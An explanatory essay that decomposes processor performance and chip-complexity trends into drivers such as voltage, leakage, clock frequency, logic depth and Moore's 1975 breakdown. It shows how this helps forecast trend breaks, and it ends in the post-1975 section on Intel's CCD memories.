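# Splitting computing trends into their drivers to forecast which will break next

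## What drove processor performance before 2005, and what stopped?

Decomposition is a method of studying the trend in an overall measure, such as processor speed, by writing it as the combined effect of several quantities that can be measured separately. The overall trend is called the aggregate trend, and the quantities behind it are its drivers. The method interests forecasters because an aggregate trend can rise smoothly while one driver approaches a limit. When that driver stops growing, the other drivers may grow faster and offset the loss, or the aggregate trend may break, which means its growth rate changes lastingly.

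Processors are the usual example of a trend with several drivers. For about thirty years from the early 1970s, engineers made transistors smaller, lowered their voltage, raised clock speeds and improved designs, often all at once. In the mid-2000s clock speeds levelled off, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing.

A transistor is an electronic switch. A voltage on its control terminal, called the gate, turns the current between two other terminals on or off. Engineers wire a few transistors together into a logic circuit that computes something simple, such as whether two inputs are both on, and a processor contains a great many of these circuits. Gate delay is the time a basic logic circuit takes to switch. A clock signal keeps the circuits in step, and the clock frequency is the number of cycles per second, so a 3.2 gigahertz processor runs 3.2 billion cycles per second.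 Instructions per cycle is the average number of instructions, such as an addition or a fetch from memory, that the processor completes in one cycle. A core is a unit that can run a program by itself; early microprocessors had one, and server chips now have dozens.

Each new generation of chips traditionally cut a transistor's length and width to about 0.7 times their previous size, which halved its area. Manufacturers traditionally named each generation after a length, such as 130 or 90 nanometres.

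With these terms, performance is a product:

performance = instructions per cycle × clock frequency × usable cores

Only usable cores count, since a program that cannot divide its work gains nothing from a second core. Because the terms multiply, so do their growth factors, meaning how many times larger each becomes in one generation. The teaching page *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* gives round figures. In the older pattern, a generation of two or three years multiplied both instructions per cycle and clock frequency by 1.4, which doubled performance on a single core. In the later pattern, clock frequency stayed flat and the number of cores doubled, so peak performance still doubled, but only for software that kept every core busy.

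Voltage does not appear in this product. It enters through heat. Each time a logic circuit changes its output it charges or discharges the wires and transistors attached to it, and the energy this takes depends on their capacitance (the charge they need per volt) and on the square of the voltage. Hence a second equation:

switching power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Activity is the share of circuits that switch in a given cycle. All this power turns into heat that has to leave the chip. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) puts the physical limit for air cooling at about 130 watts per processor, and even approaching it takes massive heat sinks and local fans. Chips were close to that limit by 2003. Shekhar Borkar, an engineer at Intel, reported that year in ACM Queue's *Getting Gigascale Chips* that a Pentium 4 at 3.2 gigahertz used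 about 75 watts and an Itanium 2 well over 100.

### Dennard's rules for shrinking a transistor

Chips did not reach the cooling limit decades earlier largely because of a set of design rules from IBM, now called Dennard scaling. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out what happens when every dimension of a transistor and its voltage shrink by the same factor k.

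The transistor's length, width and the thickness of the insulating layer under its gate all shrink to 1/k of their original values. The concentration of added impurities in the silicon rises by a factor of k, so that the electrically active regions shrink in proportion. Voltage also falls by a factor of k, so the electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, stays the same, and the electrons move at the same speed. Current falls by a factor of k. Capacitance does too, because the facing areas shrink by a factor of k² while the gap between them shrinks by a factor of k.

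The delay of a circuit is proportional to voltage times capacitance divided by current. Each of these three falls to 1/k, so the delay also falls to 1/k and the clock can run k times faster. The circuit's power is voltage times current, which falls to 1/k², and its area falls by the same factor. Power per unit of area therefore stays the same however many transistors the designer adds, and in the paper's words "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged."

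Dennard and colleagues tested the rules by building transistors at two sizes a factor of five apart (k = 5), with gate insulators 1,000 and 200 ångströms thick. The measured current-voltage curves nearly coincided once both axes for the smaller device were rescaled by five. They also found that one property, the transistor's behaviour when nominally off, did not scale. In 1974 this mattered mainly to designers of memory chips.

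In a typical generation, k is about 1.4, so twice as many transistors fit on the chip, they run 1.4 times faster, and the chip draws the same power.

Industry followed the recipe loosely. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues traced the supply voltage of microprocessors over two decades in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005). The voltage stayed at 5 volts from the 2-micrometre generation of the early 1980s to the 0.5-micrometre generation of the mid-1990s, because new chips had to work in existing systems. Manufacturers could keep it this high because they had just switched to CMOS, a circuit style that draws current almost only when an output changes, and a CMOS processor used roughly a tenth of the power of a comparable older one. After the 0.5-micrometre generation, the voltage fell in proportion to feature size, at roughly 10 volts per micrometre, until the 130-nanometre generation.

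Power density nevertheless rose about thirtyfold over the period. According to Horowitz and colleagues, this was mainly because designers doubled clock frequency every generation, while faster transistors alone would have raised it by a factor of only 1.4. Designers got the rest of the increase by having the processor do less work in each cycle and by tuning the circuits. By the early 2000s, the rise in power density had used up most of the spare cooling capacity, so further increases in frequency depended on further cuts in voltage.

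### What happens when the voltage stays put

The power equation shows the effect of losing those cuts. The table gives each term's growth factor over one generation with k = 1.4, assuming a chip area filled with the same kind of circuits at the same activity.

| Growth factor per generation | Voltage falls with size | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
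| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

In *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) derived the middle case and projected a fourfold rise in power density over two generations, a rate of increase that affordable fans cannot keep up with for long.

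In the last column, the clock is frozen, but power density still grows 1.4 times per generation because capacitance per transistor falls more slowly than the number of transistors rises. Transistor counts could therefore keep doubling within a fixed power budget only if something else changed too. Part of the explanation is that voltage kept falling for a time, though more slowly. In *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends*, energy per switching event halves each generation in the years after clocks levelled off, compared with a fall to about 0.36 of its previous value before then. By the power equation, a halving implies that voltage was still dropping by some 16 percent a generation, about half the 30 percent that Borkar reports for the 1990s. Another part is that activity fell, because designers used many of the new transistors for cache, the memory on the processor chip, where only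 a small portion switches in any cycle and power density is about a tenth of that in logic.

### Why the voltage stopped near one volt

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes the threshold voltage. Its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds this threshold. Lowering only the supply voltage slows the circuit, so for decades designers lowered both together.

The threshold, though, is also what keeps the transistor off. It corresponds to the height of an energy barrier that electrons must cross. Electrons at any temperature above absolute zero have a spread of energies, and a few always have enough to get over. The current that flows through a transistor in its off state is leakage, and it follows an exponential law:

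leakage ∝ exp(−threshold voltage / (α × kT/q))

In this formula, k is Boltzmann's constant (not the shrink factor), T is the absolute temperature, q is the charge of an electron, and α is a number around 1.3 that reflects how well the gate controls the barrier. The quantity kT/q is about 26 millivolts at room temperature. The difficulty is that, unlike everything else in Dennard's scheme, it does not shrink with the transistor.

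On a hot chip, each 100-millivolt cut in the threshold voltage multiplies a transistor's leakage by about ten. The National Research Council gives 800 millivolts as the historical threshold, at which leakage was too small to matter. Lowering the threshold to 400 millivolts raises leakage ten-thousandfold, and lowering it to 200 raises leakage another hundredfold, while the number of transistors on the chip is also doubling. Leakage started so low that its growth had no noticeable effect for many years. By the 90-nanometre generation it had become a noticeable part of the chip's power use, and at that point the voltages nearly stopped falling.

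Designers could have kept lowering the supply and threshold voltages, but this would have increased the total power needed for a given performance. A lower supply voltage reduces switching power. Keeping the speed then requires a lower threshold voltage, which increases leakage power. Total power is lowest where the two effects balance, with leakage at roughly 30 percent of switching power. Dennard, Cai and Kumar judged that high-performance chips had reached this optimum at 90 nanometres, with a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts.

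Horowitz and colleagues computed the best threshold voltage for a basic 90-nanometre circuit at two supply voltages. It was 182 millivolts with a 1-volt supply and 321 millivolts with a 0.55-volt supply. Designers could still use the lower supply, but its much thinner margin above the threshold made the circuit much slower.

Changing the transistor's material does not solve the threshold problem, because the problem comes from the spread of electron energies. Any device that controls current by raising and lowering an energy barrier has it, including transistors made from nanotubes or graphene. Cooling the chip reduces leakage, but for small and medium-sized systems the power and cost of refrigeration usually outweigh the gain. A new material did solve another problem that arrived at almost the same time, when the insulating layer under the gate became so thin that current leaked straight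 through it. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) reports that this leakage began once the layer was less than seven atoms thick. In 2007 manufacturers replaced the insulator with a hafnium-based material, and transistors continued to shrink.

### Where the break appeared

Mark Horowitz and others compiled the best-known chart of processor trends up to 2010. Karl Rupp, a computational scientist, extended it in *40 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* by recovering the older points from the published plot and adding server processors from Intel, AMD and IBM. The later edition, *48 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* (2020), covers 1971 to 2019 and plots transistor count, single-thread performance (speed on a program that uses one core), clock frequency, power and number of cores.

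The Intel 4004 of 1971 had 2,300 transistors and ran at 740 kilohertz. By the Pentium 4 of 2003, clock frequency had risen more than four-thousandfold, an average of 30% a year. Frequency then stayed at a few gigahertz, and power levelled off too. At the earlier growth rate, frequency would have reached about 125 gigahertz by 2017.

Transistor counts kept growing without such a bend. The largest disclosed count in Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* is 19 billion, for AMD's Epyc processors of 2017. That is about eight million times the count of the 4004, or a doubling every two years, the pace known as Moore's law. In the same data, the number of cores per processor stays at one for three decades, then starts to rise in the mid-2000s. *The Great CPU Stagnation* (2023) finds that the core count of the largest chip in the x86 family, used in most PCs and servers, then doubled roughly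 every three years.

Designers put the new transistors into extra cores because enlarging a single core used power inefficiently. According to a rule of thumb at Intel, doubling the logic in one core makes it only about 40 percent faster, while two smaller cores can deliver 70 to 80 percent more performance. Built in the same technology, a Pentium 4 would be about 6 times faster than the much simpler i486 of 1989 but would draw 23 times the power, so each instruction would use about four times the energy.

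Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2026), which republishes the transistor series, charts only the highest count in each year, so its line follows the largest chips rather than typical ones. Intel stopped publishing transistor counts in the mid-2010s, and the later points rely on counts from its competitors. A broader dataset, however, supports the chart's main result. Sun, Agostini and colleagues (2019), in *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, gathered data on 4,031 products released since 2000 and found transistor counts still growing exponentially.

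They also found that the clock speeds of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that run many simple operations in parallel, tripled over the same years, from about 600 megahertz to 1.8 gigahertz. Rupp's chart doesn't show this increase. Even then, GPUs ran at little more than half the clock speed of the 2003 Pentium 4. Frequency levelled off first in the chips where it was already highest, which fits a limit on power much better than a universal speed limit on transistors.

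The decline in supply voltage slowed at the 130-nanometre generation, and in high-performance processors as early as the 180-nanometre generation, which went into production around 1999. Clock frequencies kept rising for about five more years. Rupp's chart does not include supply voltage among its five series, so someone reading it would say that frequency was the driver that failed. Smaller transistors could still switch faster after 2005, as Dennard, Cai and Kumar assumed in their projections, but falling voltage no longer freed up power for higher speeds, so each increase in speed used up more of the power budget.

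## How is a performance trend split into its drivers?

A decomposition for forecasting needs both the formula that combines the drivers and the limits that connect them. The simplest formula is a product, like the one for processor performance. Supply voltage does not appear in that formula, yet clock frequency stopped rising because voltage nearly stopped falling.

### Drivers that multiply

If one driver grows eightfold and another sevenfold, their product grows 56-fold, and it is not obvious how much of the 56 belongs to each. Logarithms give an answer, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

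ln(growth of total) = ln(growth of driver 1) + ln(growth of driver 2) + ...

A driver's share is its log growth divided by the sum of all the drivers' log growth. If one driver grows 8-fold and the other 7-fold, their natural logarithms are 2.08 and 1.95, so their shares are 52 and 48 percent. Ordinary percentages do not add up, since two drivers that each grow 50 percent raise their product by 125 percent rather than 100.

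*Circuits and Interconnects In Aggressively Scaled CMOS* (Horowitz, 2000) gives the figures needed to split the performance growth of Intel's processors, from the 386 of 1985 to the Pentium II, into its drivers. In each generation, faster transistors multiplied clock frequency by 1.4, and designers multiplied it by 1.4 again by fitting less logic into each cycle. Better processor designs and compilers (the programs that translate source code into processor instructions) multiplied the work done per cycle by 1.5. Together, these drivers multiplied performance by about 2.9 per generation. On a log scale, they contributed 31, 31 and 38 percent of the growth, respectively.

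Economists use the same arithmetic under the name growth accounting. The lecture notes *Growth Accounting / Solow Residual* start from the formula

output = A × capital^α × labour^(1−α)

where A is productivity and α lies between 0 and 1. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum in which each input's growth counts in proportion to its exponent. With the common value α = 1/3, 3 percent more capital adds about 1 percent to output. Exponents matter for processors too. By Intel's rule of thumb that doubling a core's logic makes it about 40 percent faster, the amount of logic has an exponent of one half.

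Economists estimate the growth of A by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from the growth of output. The remainder is called the residual. Whelan (2021), in *Growth Accounting*, describes it as a "backed out" figure that makes things add up. Robert Solow's 1957 study attributed 87.5 percent of the growth in American output per worker to the residual. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Growth Accounting*, Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches explained the large residual ten years later by adjusting the measures of capital, and such adjustments also caused disputes.

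A residual therefore includes real progress, the effects of unmeasured drivers, and errors in measuring the others. It also has no known limit, so a forecaster who extrapolates it is again extrapolating a curve without knowing what produces it.

Drivers that share a cause can fail together. Shrinking the transistor made gates faster, left room for more cores and cache, and cut the energy of each switching event. If shrinking ended, all of these would weaken at once. Suppose four drivers each have a 10 percent chance of stopping in a given year. If they stop independently, the chance that all four stop in that year is 1 in 10,000. If a single shared cause stops them all, the chance is 1 in 10. The drivers' separate curves look the same in both cases until the stop, so a forecaster can tell which odds apply only by knowing the mechanism.

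Designers can also trade one driver for another. In *The Optimal Logic Depth Per Pipeline Stage is 6 to 8 FO4*, Hrishikesh, Jouppi and colleagues (2002) simulated a processor that executes instructions in program order and cut the useful logic in each cycle from 10 gate delays to 6. The clock ran 50 percent faster, but performance rose by only about 9 percent because instructions per cycle fell by more than a quarter. A forecast that held instructions per cycle constant would have predicted a 50 percent gain.

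### When the scarcest input sets the total

Multiplication assumes that growth in any driver raises the total. In many production processes every input is necessary and none can replace another, and then the formula is a minimum:

total = the smallest of (what input 1 allows, what input 2 allows, ...)

When production needs inputs in a fixed ratio, the scarcest input limits output. For example, a server company might be able to buy enough processors for 100,000 servers this year and enough memory modules for 200,000, so it builds 100,000. If the supply of processors grows 30 percent a year and the supply of memory grows 20 percent, the company's output grows 30 percent a year until processors catch up with memory, which takes almost nine years. After that, memory limits output, which grows 20 percent a year. The output trend breaks even though neither driver's growth rate has changed.

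To forecast this break, the forecaster needs to know how much slack each input has as well as the growth rates. Shares of growth aren't meaningful here either, because processors account for all of the growth in the early years, when extra memory would have added nothing. Multiplying the two growth factors would give 56 percent a year, which the company never reaches.

Processors combine the two formulas. Performance is a product, but the heat that a cooler can remove limits switching power, which is also a product. Designers can raise frequency and add circuits without a trade-off until switching power reaches that limit. After that, they must offset each increase by reducing another factor in that product.

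In 2005 Horowitz and colleagues listed three ways to keep shrinking transistors without exceeding the power limit: lowering the voltage further, leaving more of the circuits idle and making the chips smaller. The power equation determines how much these changes must achieve together, but not which of them designers will choose.

### How long a stop takes to show

If performance is the product of four drivers that each grow by a factor of 1.2 a year, it grows by a factor of 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, a year. If one driver stops growing, performance still grows by a factor of 1.2³, or about 1.73, a year. Someone who sees only the total could mistake the slowdown for one weak year.

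In log terms, each driver contributes 0.182 a year, so the total drops from 0.729 to 0.547. Suppose that each driver's yearly log growth also varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently of the others, and that the forecaster knows the past average exactly. After n years the measured average for one driver has a standard error of 0.1/√n. Variances of independent quantities add, so the total has a standard deviation of 0.2 and a standard error of 0.2/√n. A common test signals a break when growth falls short by more than two standard errors. The expected shortfall is 0.182 in both series, which gives:

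- driver's own series: 2 × 0.1/√n < 0.182, so n > 1.2
- total: 2 × 0.2/√n < 0.182, so n > 4.8

Counted in whole years, the test needs two years of data on the driver to detect that it has stopped, but five years of data on the total to detect the break. Because chance can delay the signal, the test still misses the stopped driver in nearly three cases out of ten after two years, and the break in the total about half the time after five.

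In practice, forecasters have to estimate the past average. If they use ten years of data, the driver's own series still needs less than two years, while the total needs more than nine.

The advantage of tracking the drivers separately depends on their noise being independent. When designers trade one driver against another, a weak year for one tends to be a strong year for the other, so their noise partly cancels in the total. A correlation of −0.25 between every pair of the four drivers would eliminate the advantage.

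Watching more series also produces more false alarms, in which the test signals a stop while the driver is still growing. A steady driver fails a single two-standard-error test by chance about 2.3 percent of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 9 percent with four drivers and 37 percent with twenty. Raising the threshold to about 2.5 standard errors brings the risk for four drivers back to 2.3 percent, and detecting a real stop from the driver's own series still takes only about two years.

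All of this concerns a driver that has already stopped. Years of steady growth don't show whether next year will be different. To predict a stop, a forecaster needs to identify a limit using evidence other than the trend, such as how much heat a fan can remove, and estimate how close the driver is to that limit.

### Manufacturing and design in CPU DB

In *CPU DB*, Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues (2012) split four decades of processor history in this way to find how much of the growth in performance came from better manufacturing and how much from better design and software. Their database covers 790 processors from 17 manufacturers, with data ranging from voltage and chip area to benchmark scores.

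A processor of 1985 differs from one of 2010 in its transistors and also in its design. Since nobody was going to manufacture all the old designs in a modern factory, the team estimated how fast they would have run. For this they used the FO4 delay, which is the time an inverter (a circuit that turns on into off and off into on) takes to drive four copies of itself. Shrinking speeds up different kinds of logic gate by similar factors, so one simple gate can represent the rest:

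new frequency = old frequency × (old FO4 delay / new FO4 delay)

The estimate ignores delay in the wires, which the team called slightly optimistic. Main memory has sped up far less than processors, so an old design with a faster clock would spend more of its cycles waiting for data. To correct for this, the team gave the old design an imaginary cache four times larger for each doubling of frequency. This relies on the empirical rule that quadrupling a cache halves the rate at which the processor fails to find its data there. Performance then rises in proportion to frequency, and the larger cache adds to the old design's area and energy use.

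Performance was measured by scores on SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of test programs. Many older chips had scores only on earlier versions of the test, so the team converted these using the average ratio between scores on machines tested on both versions.

Manufacturing and design contributed almost equally. With the effect of faster gates removed, performance still improved about a hundredfold after the 386, and that gain came from design and software. The split can be checked against the same source's figure for transistor area. Area shrank by a factor of almost 4,000 over the same 25 years, so lengths shrank about 63-fold. If gate delay fell in proportion, manufacturing accounts for 47 percent of the improvement on a log scale, and design and software for 53 percent.

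In Horowitz's figures from 2000, manufacturing accounts for only 31 percent. Part of the gap probably comes from the periods covered. The chips in his data end in the late 1990s, when designers were still cutting the logic in each cycle, while CPU DB continues into years when they were putting some of it back. A driver's share in one period may therefore be a poor guide to its share in the next.

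The hundredfold contribution of design and software is a residual, so it includes any gains not attributed to other drivers. Scores on Libquantum, one program in the SPEC set, rose 18-fold on the same Intel hardware because newer compilers could optimise its central loop. Many testers also switched on a compiler option that can spread the work over several cores, so some "single-core" scores may include gains from parallelism.

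Danowitz and colleagues checked their normalisation against Pollack's rule, Intel's square-root rule of thumb. Normalised performance grew with chip area to the power 0.46, close to the rule's one half. The exponent for transistor count was 0.37, which is further from one half, but the team counted both results as agreeing with the rule.

Another check is to measure the drivers separately and see whether their product matches the total. Transistor counts grew 16,000-fold from the 386. Smaller features account for a factor of almost 4,000, and the largest Intel chips of 2012 had 2.9 times the 386's area. Designers had also packed transistors four times more tightly relative to the feature size by 2005, but then lost about half of that gain, leaving a factor of about two. The product is roughly 23,000, reasonably close to 16,000 given that the area figure is for the largest chips. The team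 did not know why packing had become looser after 2005, but suspected stricter design rules, sturdier circuits and a smaller share of cache.

### Power that should have risen 200-fold

The same data allow a calculation of how much hotter chips should have become. From the 386 to the Pentium 4, feature size improved 16 times, supply voltage fell about fourfold and clock frequency rose 200 times. Capacitance per unit of area grows as features shrink, so it rose 16-fold. By the power equation, power density should therefore have changed by

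16 × 200 / 4² = 200

The measured rise was 32-fold. Danowitz and colleagues also calculated how much power a 386 design would use if it were scaled up to match the performance of newer chips. The actual chips used about an eighth as much. They credited circuit and design improvements such as clock gating, which stops the clock signal in idle parts of the chip. These savings had grown for years, then levelled off at about eightfold. With energy savings from manufacturing also slowing, the team called the plateau "not a good sign" for further growth in performance.

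Voltage had fallen more slowly than Dennard scaling requires. It had dropped fourfold while feature size shrank sixteenfold, which matches a square-root rule. Had voltage also fallen 16-fold, the same calculation would give a rise in power density of only 12.5 times. The team fitted a curve to the generations from 0.6 micrometres to 130 nanometres and got an exponent of 0.63, so each halving of feature size lowered voltage by about 35 percent. In 2006, Dennard and colleagues had found a square-root relation in IBM records covering a longer period. They believed that engineers lowered voltage gradually to keep performance growing smoothly while avoiding a rapid rise in leakage.

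Horowitz and colleagues had described the same decline in 2005 as roughly proportional to feature size. Over the few generations they plotted, a proportional line and a shallower one are hard to tell apart by eye, but they imply different causes for the rise in power density. Under proportional scaling, power density rose mainly because designers wanted higher clock speeds. Under the square-root rule, it would have risen by a factor of about 1.4 per generation even if frequency had only kept pace with the gates.

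### Splitting clock frequency again

A driver can have drivers of its own. One clock cycle has to be long enough for a signal to pass through a certain number of gates, so

clock frequency = 1 / (gate delay × logic depth)

where logic depth is the number of gate delays in a cycle. Manufacturing reduces gate delay. Designers reduce logic depth by pipelining, which divides the handling of each instruction into stages, as on an assembly line, with one cycle for each stage. More stages mean less logic in each and a shorter cycle. The 386 had two stages, and the last major version of the Pentium 4 had more than thirty.

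Hrishikesh and colleagues applied this split to seven generations of Intel processors. From 1990 to 2002, clock frequency rose by a factor of about 60, from 33 megahertz to 2 gigahertz. Gates became 8 times faster as features shrank from 1,000 to 130 nanometres, and logic depth fell by a factor of 7, from 84 FO4 delays to 12. An FO4 delay is about 0.36 nanoseconds per micrometre of gate length, so 84 of them at 1 micrometre take 30 nanoseconds, which is one cycle at 33 megahertz.

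Other estimates of logic depth differ, but all show it falling. A lecture in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Wires* (2005) puts the 386 generation at around 50 FO4 delays and the Pentium 4 at around 16, a threefold fall. The sources assume different gate delays and compare different chips, and by 2002 the actual gate length in Intel's factories could be well below the nominal one. Danowitz and colleagues estimated that without the fall in logic depth, processors in 2012 would have run at only about 500 megahertz.

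Splitting frequency into gate delay and logic depth shows that both kept changing after frequency stalled. Gate delay continued to fall. Logic depth, which had fallen for fifteen years, began to rise because designers went back to shorter pipelines that did more work in each cycle. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so frequency stayed flat.

Designers reversed course because of power. In *Optimizing Pipelines for Power and Performance* (2002), Srinivasan, Brooks and colleagues at IBM had used power measurements from an existing processor's circuits to look for the best pipeline. Each extra stage needs more latches, which hold a result until the next cycle and use power whether or not the result is useful. Studies that considered performance alone had put the best cycle at 8 to 11 FO4 delays. Counting power as well, Srinivasan and colleagues found that the best cycle was about 18.

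Lengthening the clock cycle from 12 gate delays to 18 lowers frequency by a third if the gates stay the same. Gates that become 1.4 times faster each generation make up the loss in a little over one generation, so the longer cycle explains a few flat years after 2004. But frequency in Rupp's data stayed flat until 2019, and the power ceiling itself must explain most of that period.

### Which strains were visible before 2005

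Engineers had the most precise warning about logic depth, because they could calculate a floor for it. In *Clock Rate versus IPC* (2000), Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues noted that even a highly optimised circuit needs 5.5 gate delays to add two 64-bit numbers. If the next instruction uses the sum, the processor must finish the addition within one cycle to avoid waiting. Storing the result and returning it to the adder takes more time, so they judged that a cycle of 8 delays would be difficult to achieve and a shorter one might be impossible. Horowitz gave similar limits the same year, calling anything under 16 hard and anything under 8 very hard. Hrishikesh and colleagues later used simulation to arrive at 7.8 delays, of which 1.8 were overhead for latches and imperfect clock timing.

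In Agarwal and colleagues' data, Intel's chips went from 53 gate delays per clock cycle in 1992 to 15 in 2000, and deeper pipelines were adding 15 to 20 percent to clock frequency each year. At that pace, the remaining reduction from 15 to 8 would take about four years, until 2004. That date is almost exactly right, and it could not have been calculated from the overall trend in clock frequency alone.

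The mechanism was only partly right. Intel's designers went back to longer pipeline stages before they reached 8 gate delays per stage. Agarwal and colleagues expected clock frequency to keep following gate speed once pipelining was exhausted, so that its growth would slow from 50 percent a year to between 12 and 17 percent. Hrishikesh and colleagues allowed for one more doubling from pipelining, followed by growth of 12 to 20 percent a year. Growth instead fell to about zero. Both teams had modelled processor speed without a limit on power.

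Borkar (1999) foresaw the power limit in *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* by extrapolating each term of the power equation separately, using data from Intel's chips. In each generation, frequency would double, voltage would fall 30 percent, capacitance per unit of area would rise 30 to 35 percent and chip area would grow 25 percent. Together these trends would have taken a processor from 100 watts in 1999 to about 2,000 watts in 2010, or to roughly 10,000 if voltage stopped falling. No ordinary computer could cool such a chip, so at least one of the trends had to break.

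Borkar did not expect frequency to be the trend that broke. He proposed limiting chips to about 15 millimetres, presumably on each side, which would hold power near 100 watts, and continuing to lower the voltage. But the decline in voltage was among the first trends to end. His decomposition showed convincingly that the trends could not all continue, but it did not identify which would end.

The leakage problem was also foreseeable. Borkar assumed that leakage current per micrometre of transistor width would grow fivefold each generation, and he warned that leakage would become a large part of total power. Horowitz's slides list threshold voltages for past generations but show question marks for the three from 180 to 100 nanometres. He nevertheless thought leakage would be easier to deal with than power, and told designers that transistors would simply leak.

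Many engineers at the time were more worried about wires. In *Will Physical Scalability Sabotage Performance Gains?*, Matzke (1997) predicted that performance gains would fall off because wires were not keeping pace with transistors and a signal would reach only a small part of the chip in one cycle. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that in 35-nanometre chips with a very fast clock, a signal would reach less than 0.4 percent of the chip in one cycle. Horowitz agreed that wires across the whole chip would become a serious problem, but showed that wires within a small block of circuits would almost keep pace with the gates.

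A forecaster who tracked the drivers carefully in 2000 would therefore have seen at least four under strain: logic depth, power, leakage and wires. This was more useful than the smooth curve of clock frequency, which gave no warning. Accounts written since 2005 concentrate on power and leakage because those turned out to matter most, but their priority is not so clear in the literature of 2000.

Some of the evidence came only after the break. Dennard and colleagues published the square-root relation for voltage in 2006, and Danowitz and colleagues reported the end of the eightfold design savings in 2012. Voltage also became harder to measure just as its decline slowed. Modern processors adjust their operating voltage within a range, and their data sheets list only that range. From the 130-nanometre generation onward, CPU DB could plot only the maximum voltage that each manufacturer allowed.

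## Did Gordon Moore's 1975 breakdown predict the slowdown in chip complexity?

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, used the same method nearly 25 years before Borkar extrapolated the terms of the power equation. Moore called the number of components (transistors, resistors, diodes and capacitors) on a chip its complexity. In 1975 he split the growth in complexity into three drivers, judged how far each could still go, and forecast that growth would slow. The outcome has been known for decades, so the forecast can be checked driver by driver.

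### The extrapolation of 1965

Moore had made a simpler forecast in 1965, when he was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and *Electronics* magazine asked him to predict the industry's next ten years. As he recounts in *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), he plotted Fairchild's products from a single transistor in 1959 to a chip with about sixty components that the company was about to release. On a logarithmic scale, the points fell close to a straight line, with the number of components per chip doubling every year. He extended the line to 1975 and arrived at about 65,000 components.

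In 1965, Moore argued that existing production methods would be good enough for chip complexity to keep doubling every year, but he did not analyze what caused the doubling. His forecast of a thousandfold increase by 1975 was still close. The most complex chip he could point to that year had about 32,000 components, half the number he had predicted, so he was off by one year's growth.

Tuomi is less impressed in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, because the 1965 forecast concerned the chip with the lowest cost per component, whereas the 1975 check used the most complex chip available. Moore also conceded in 1979 that between 1965 and 1968 the industry had made no chips as complex as the line predicted. The line therefore described an upper limit that chips reached only in some years. Even so, the points up to 1975 showed no sign of a slowdown, so a forecaster with only the curve would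 have extended it again.

### Splitting a 65,000-fold increase

Sixteen annual doublings from 1959 to 1975 multiplied chip complexity by 65,536. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore looked for the sources of this increase.

The largest chips had grown about 20 times in area. Lines had also narrowed, from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. Component density rises with the inverse square of the line width, or strictly of the average width of the lines and the spaces between them, which gives a 25-fold increase. Moore got a factor of 32 by fitting a straight line to the data for the whole period. Larger chips and finer lines together account for a factor of 640, which leaves a factor of about 100 unexplained. Moore credited this to "circuit and device cleverness".

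| Driver | Growth, 1959–1975 | Growth factor per year | Share of log growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area | 20 | 1.21 | 27% |
| Finer lines | 32 | 1.24 | 31% |
| Cleverness (residual) | 102 | 1.34 | 42% |
| Total | 65,536 | 2.00 | 100% |

Tuomi objects that Moore took the total from the trend line and not from a real chip. The 1975 chip stored 16,384 bits, and Moore counted two components per bit, for a total of 32,768. The residual is then 51, half of what Moore reported. Some of the "cleverness" was thus only the gap between the trend line and the last data point, an error that any residual would absorb. The correction doesn't change the ranking, since 51 is still larger than 32 or 20. It also doesn't change the growth rate that Moore's method predicts once cleverness runs out, because that rate depends only on the other two drivers.

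### What Moore expected of each driver

A larger chip is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it, so chip area could grow only as fast as manufacturers reduced the density of defects. Moore saw nothing fundamental about these defects and thought the effort of removing them would continue to be worthwhile. He expected chips about 0.3 inches square by 1980 and no change in the trend for several years.

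Moore was even more confident about line width. Individual transistors with features smaller than a micrometre already worked in 1975, so he expected no basic problem before lines and spaces reached about one micrometre. Shrinking them from 5 micrometres to 1 would raise density 25-fold and, at the past rate, take about fifteen years.

Unlike the other drivers, cleverness had a limit. Designers had gained density mainly by eliminating wasted space, such as the strips that isolated one component from the next, and they could do this only until the whole chip was in use. The chip behind Moore's 1975 data point was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a memory that holds each bit as a small packet of charge and passes it along a row of gates. It needs no electrical contacts inside the array, and its gates can sit as close together as the manufacturing process allows, so almost no wasted space was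 left to remove. Moore doubted that better packing could contribute even another factor of four, and he expected any gain that large only in memories that read their bits out in sequence, so he took four as the limit.

If gains from cleverness continued at their past rate, a factor of 1.34 a year, a factor of four would be used up in just under five years. This agrees with Moore's forecast that by the end of the decade, complexity would be doubling about every two years instead of every year. He also predicted chips with several million components within ten years.

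Moore's figures imply a slightly faster pace than a doubling every two years. Larger chips and finer lines together multiplied complexity by 1.5 a year, which doubles it every 21 months. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Moore explained that they had supplied closer to 60 percent of past progress, but he did not trust the data that far and rounded their share to half. Keeping half the log growth of an annual doubling gives a doubling every two years.

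### After 1975

The slowdown came almost immediately, about five years earlier than Moore had forecast. Intel's CCD memories failed because alpha particles from the packaging material released enough charge inside the silicon to erase stored bits at random. Ordinary memory chips had the same problem, but CCDs were especially sensitive to it, for the same reason that they make good camera sensors. According to Tuomi, Intel sold the 16-kilobit CCD for only a few months. The larger versions that Moore had been counting on never reached the market.

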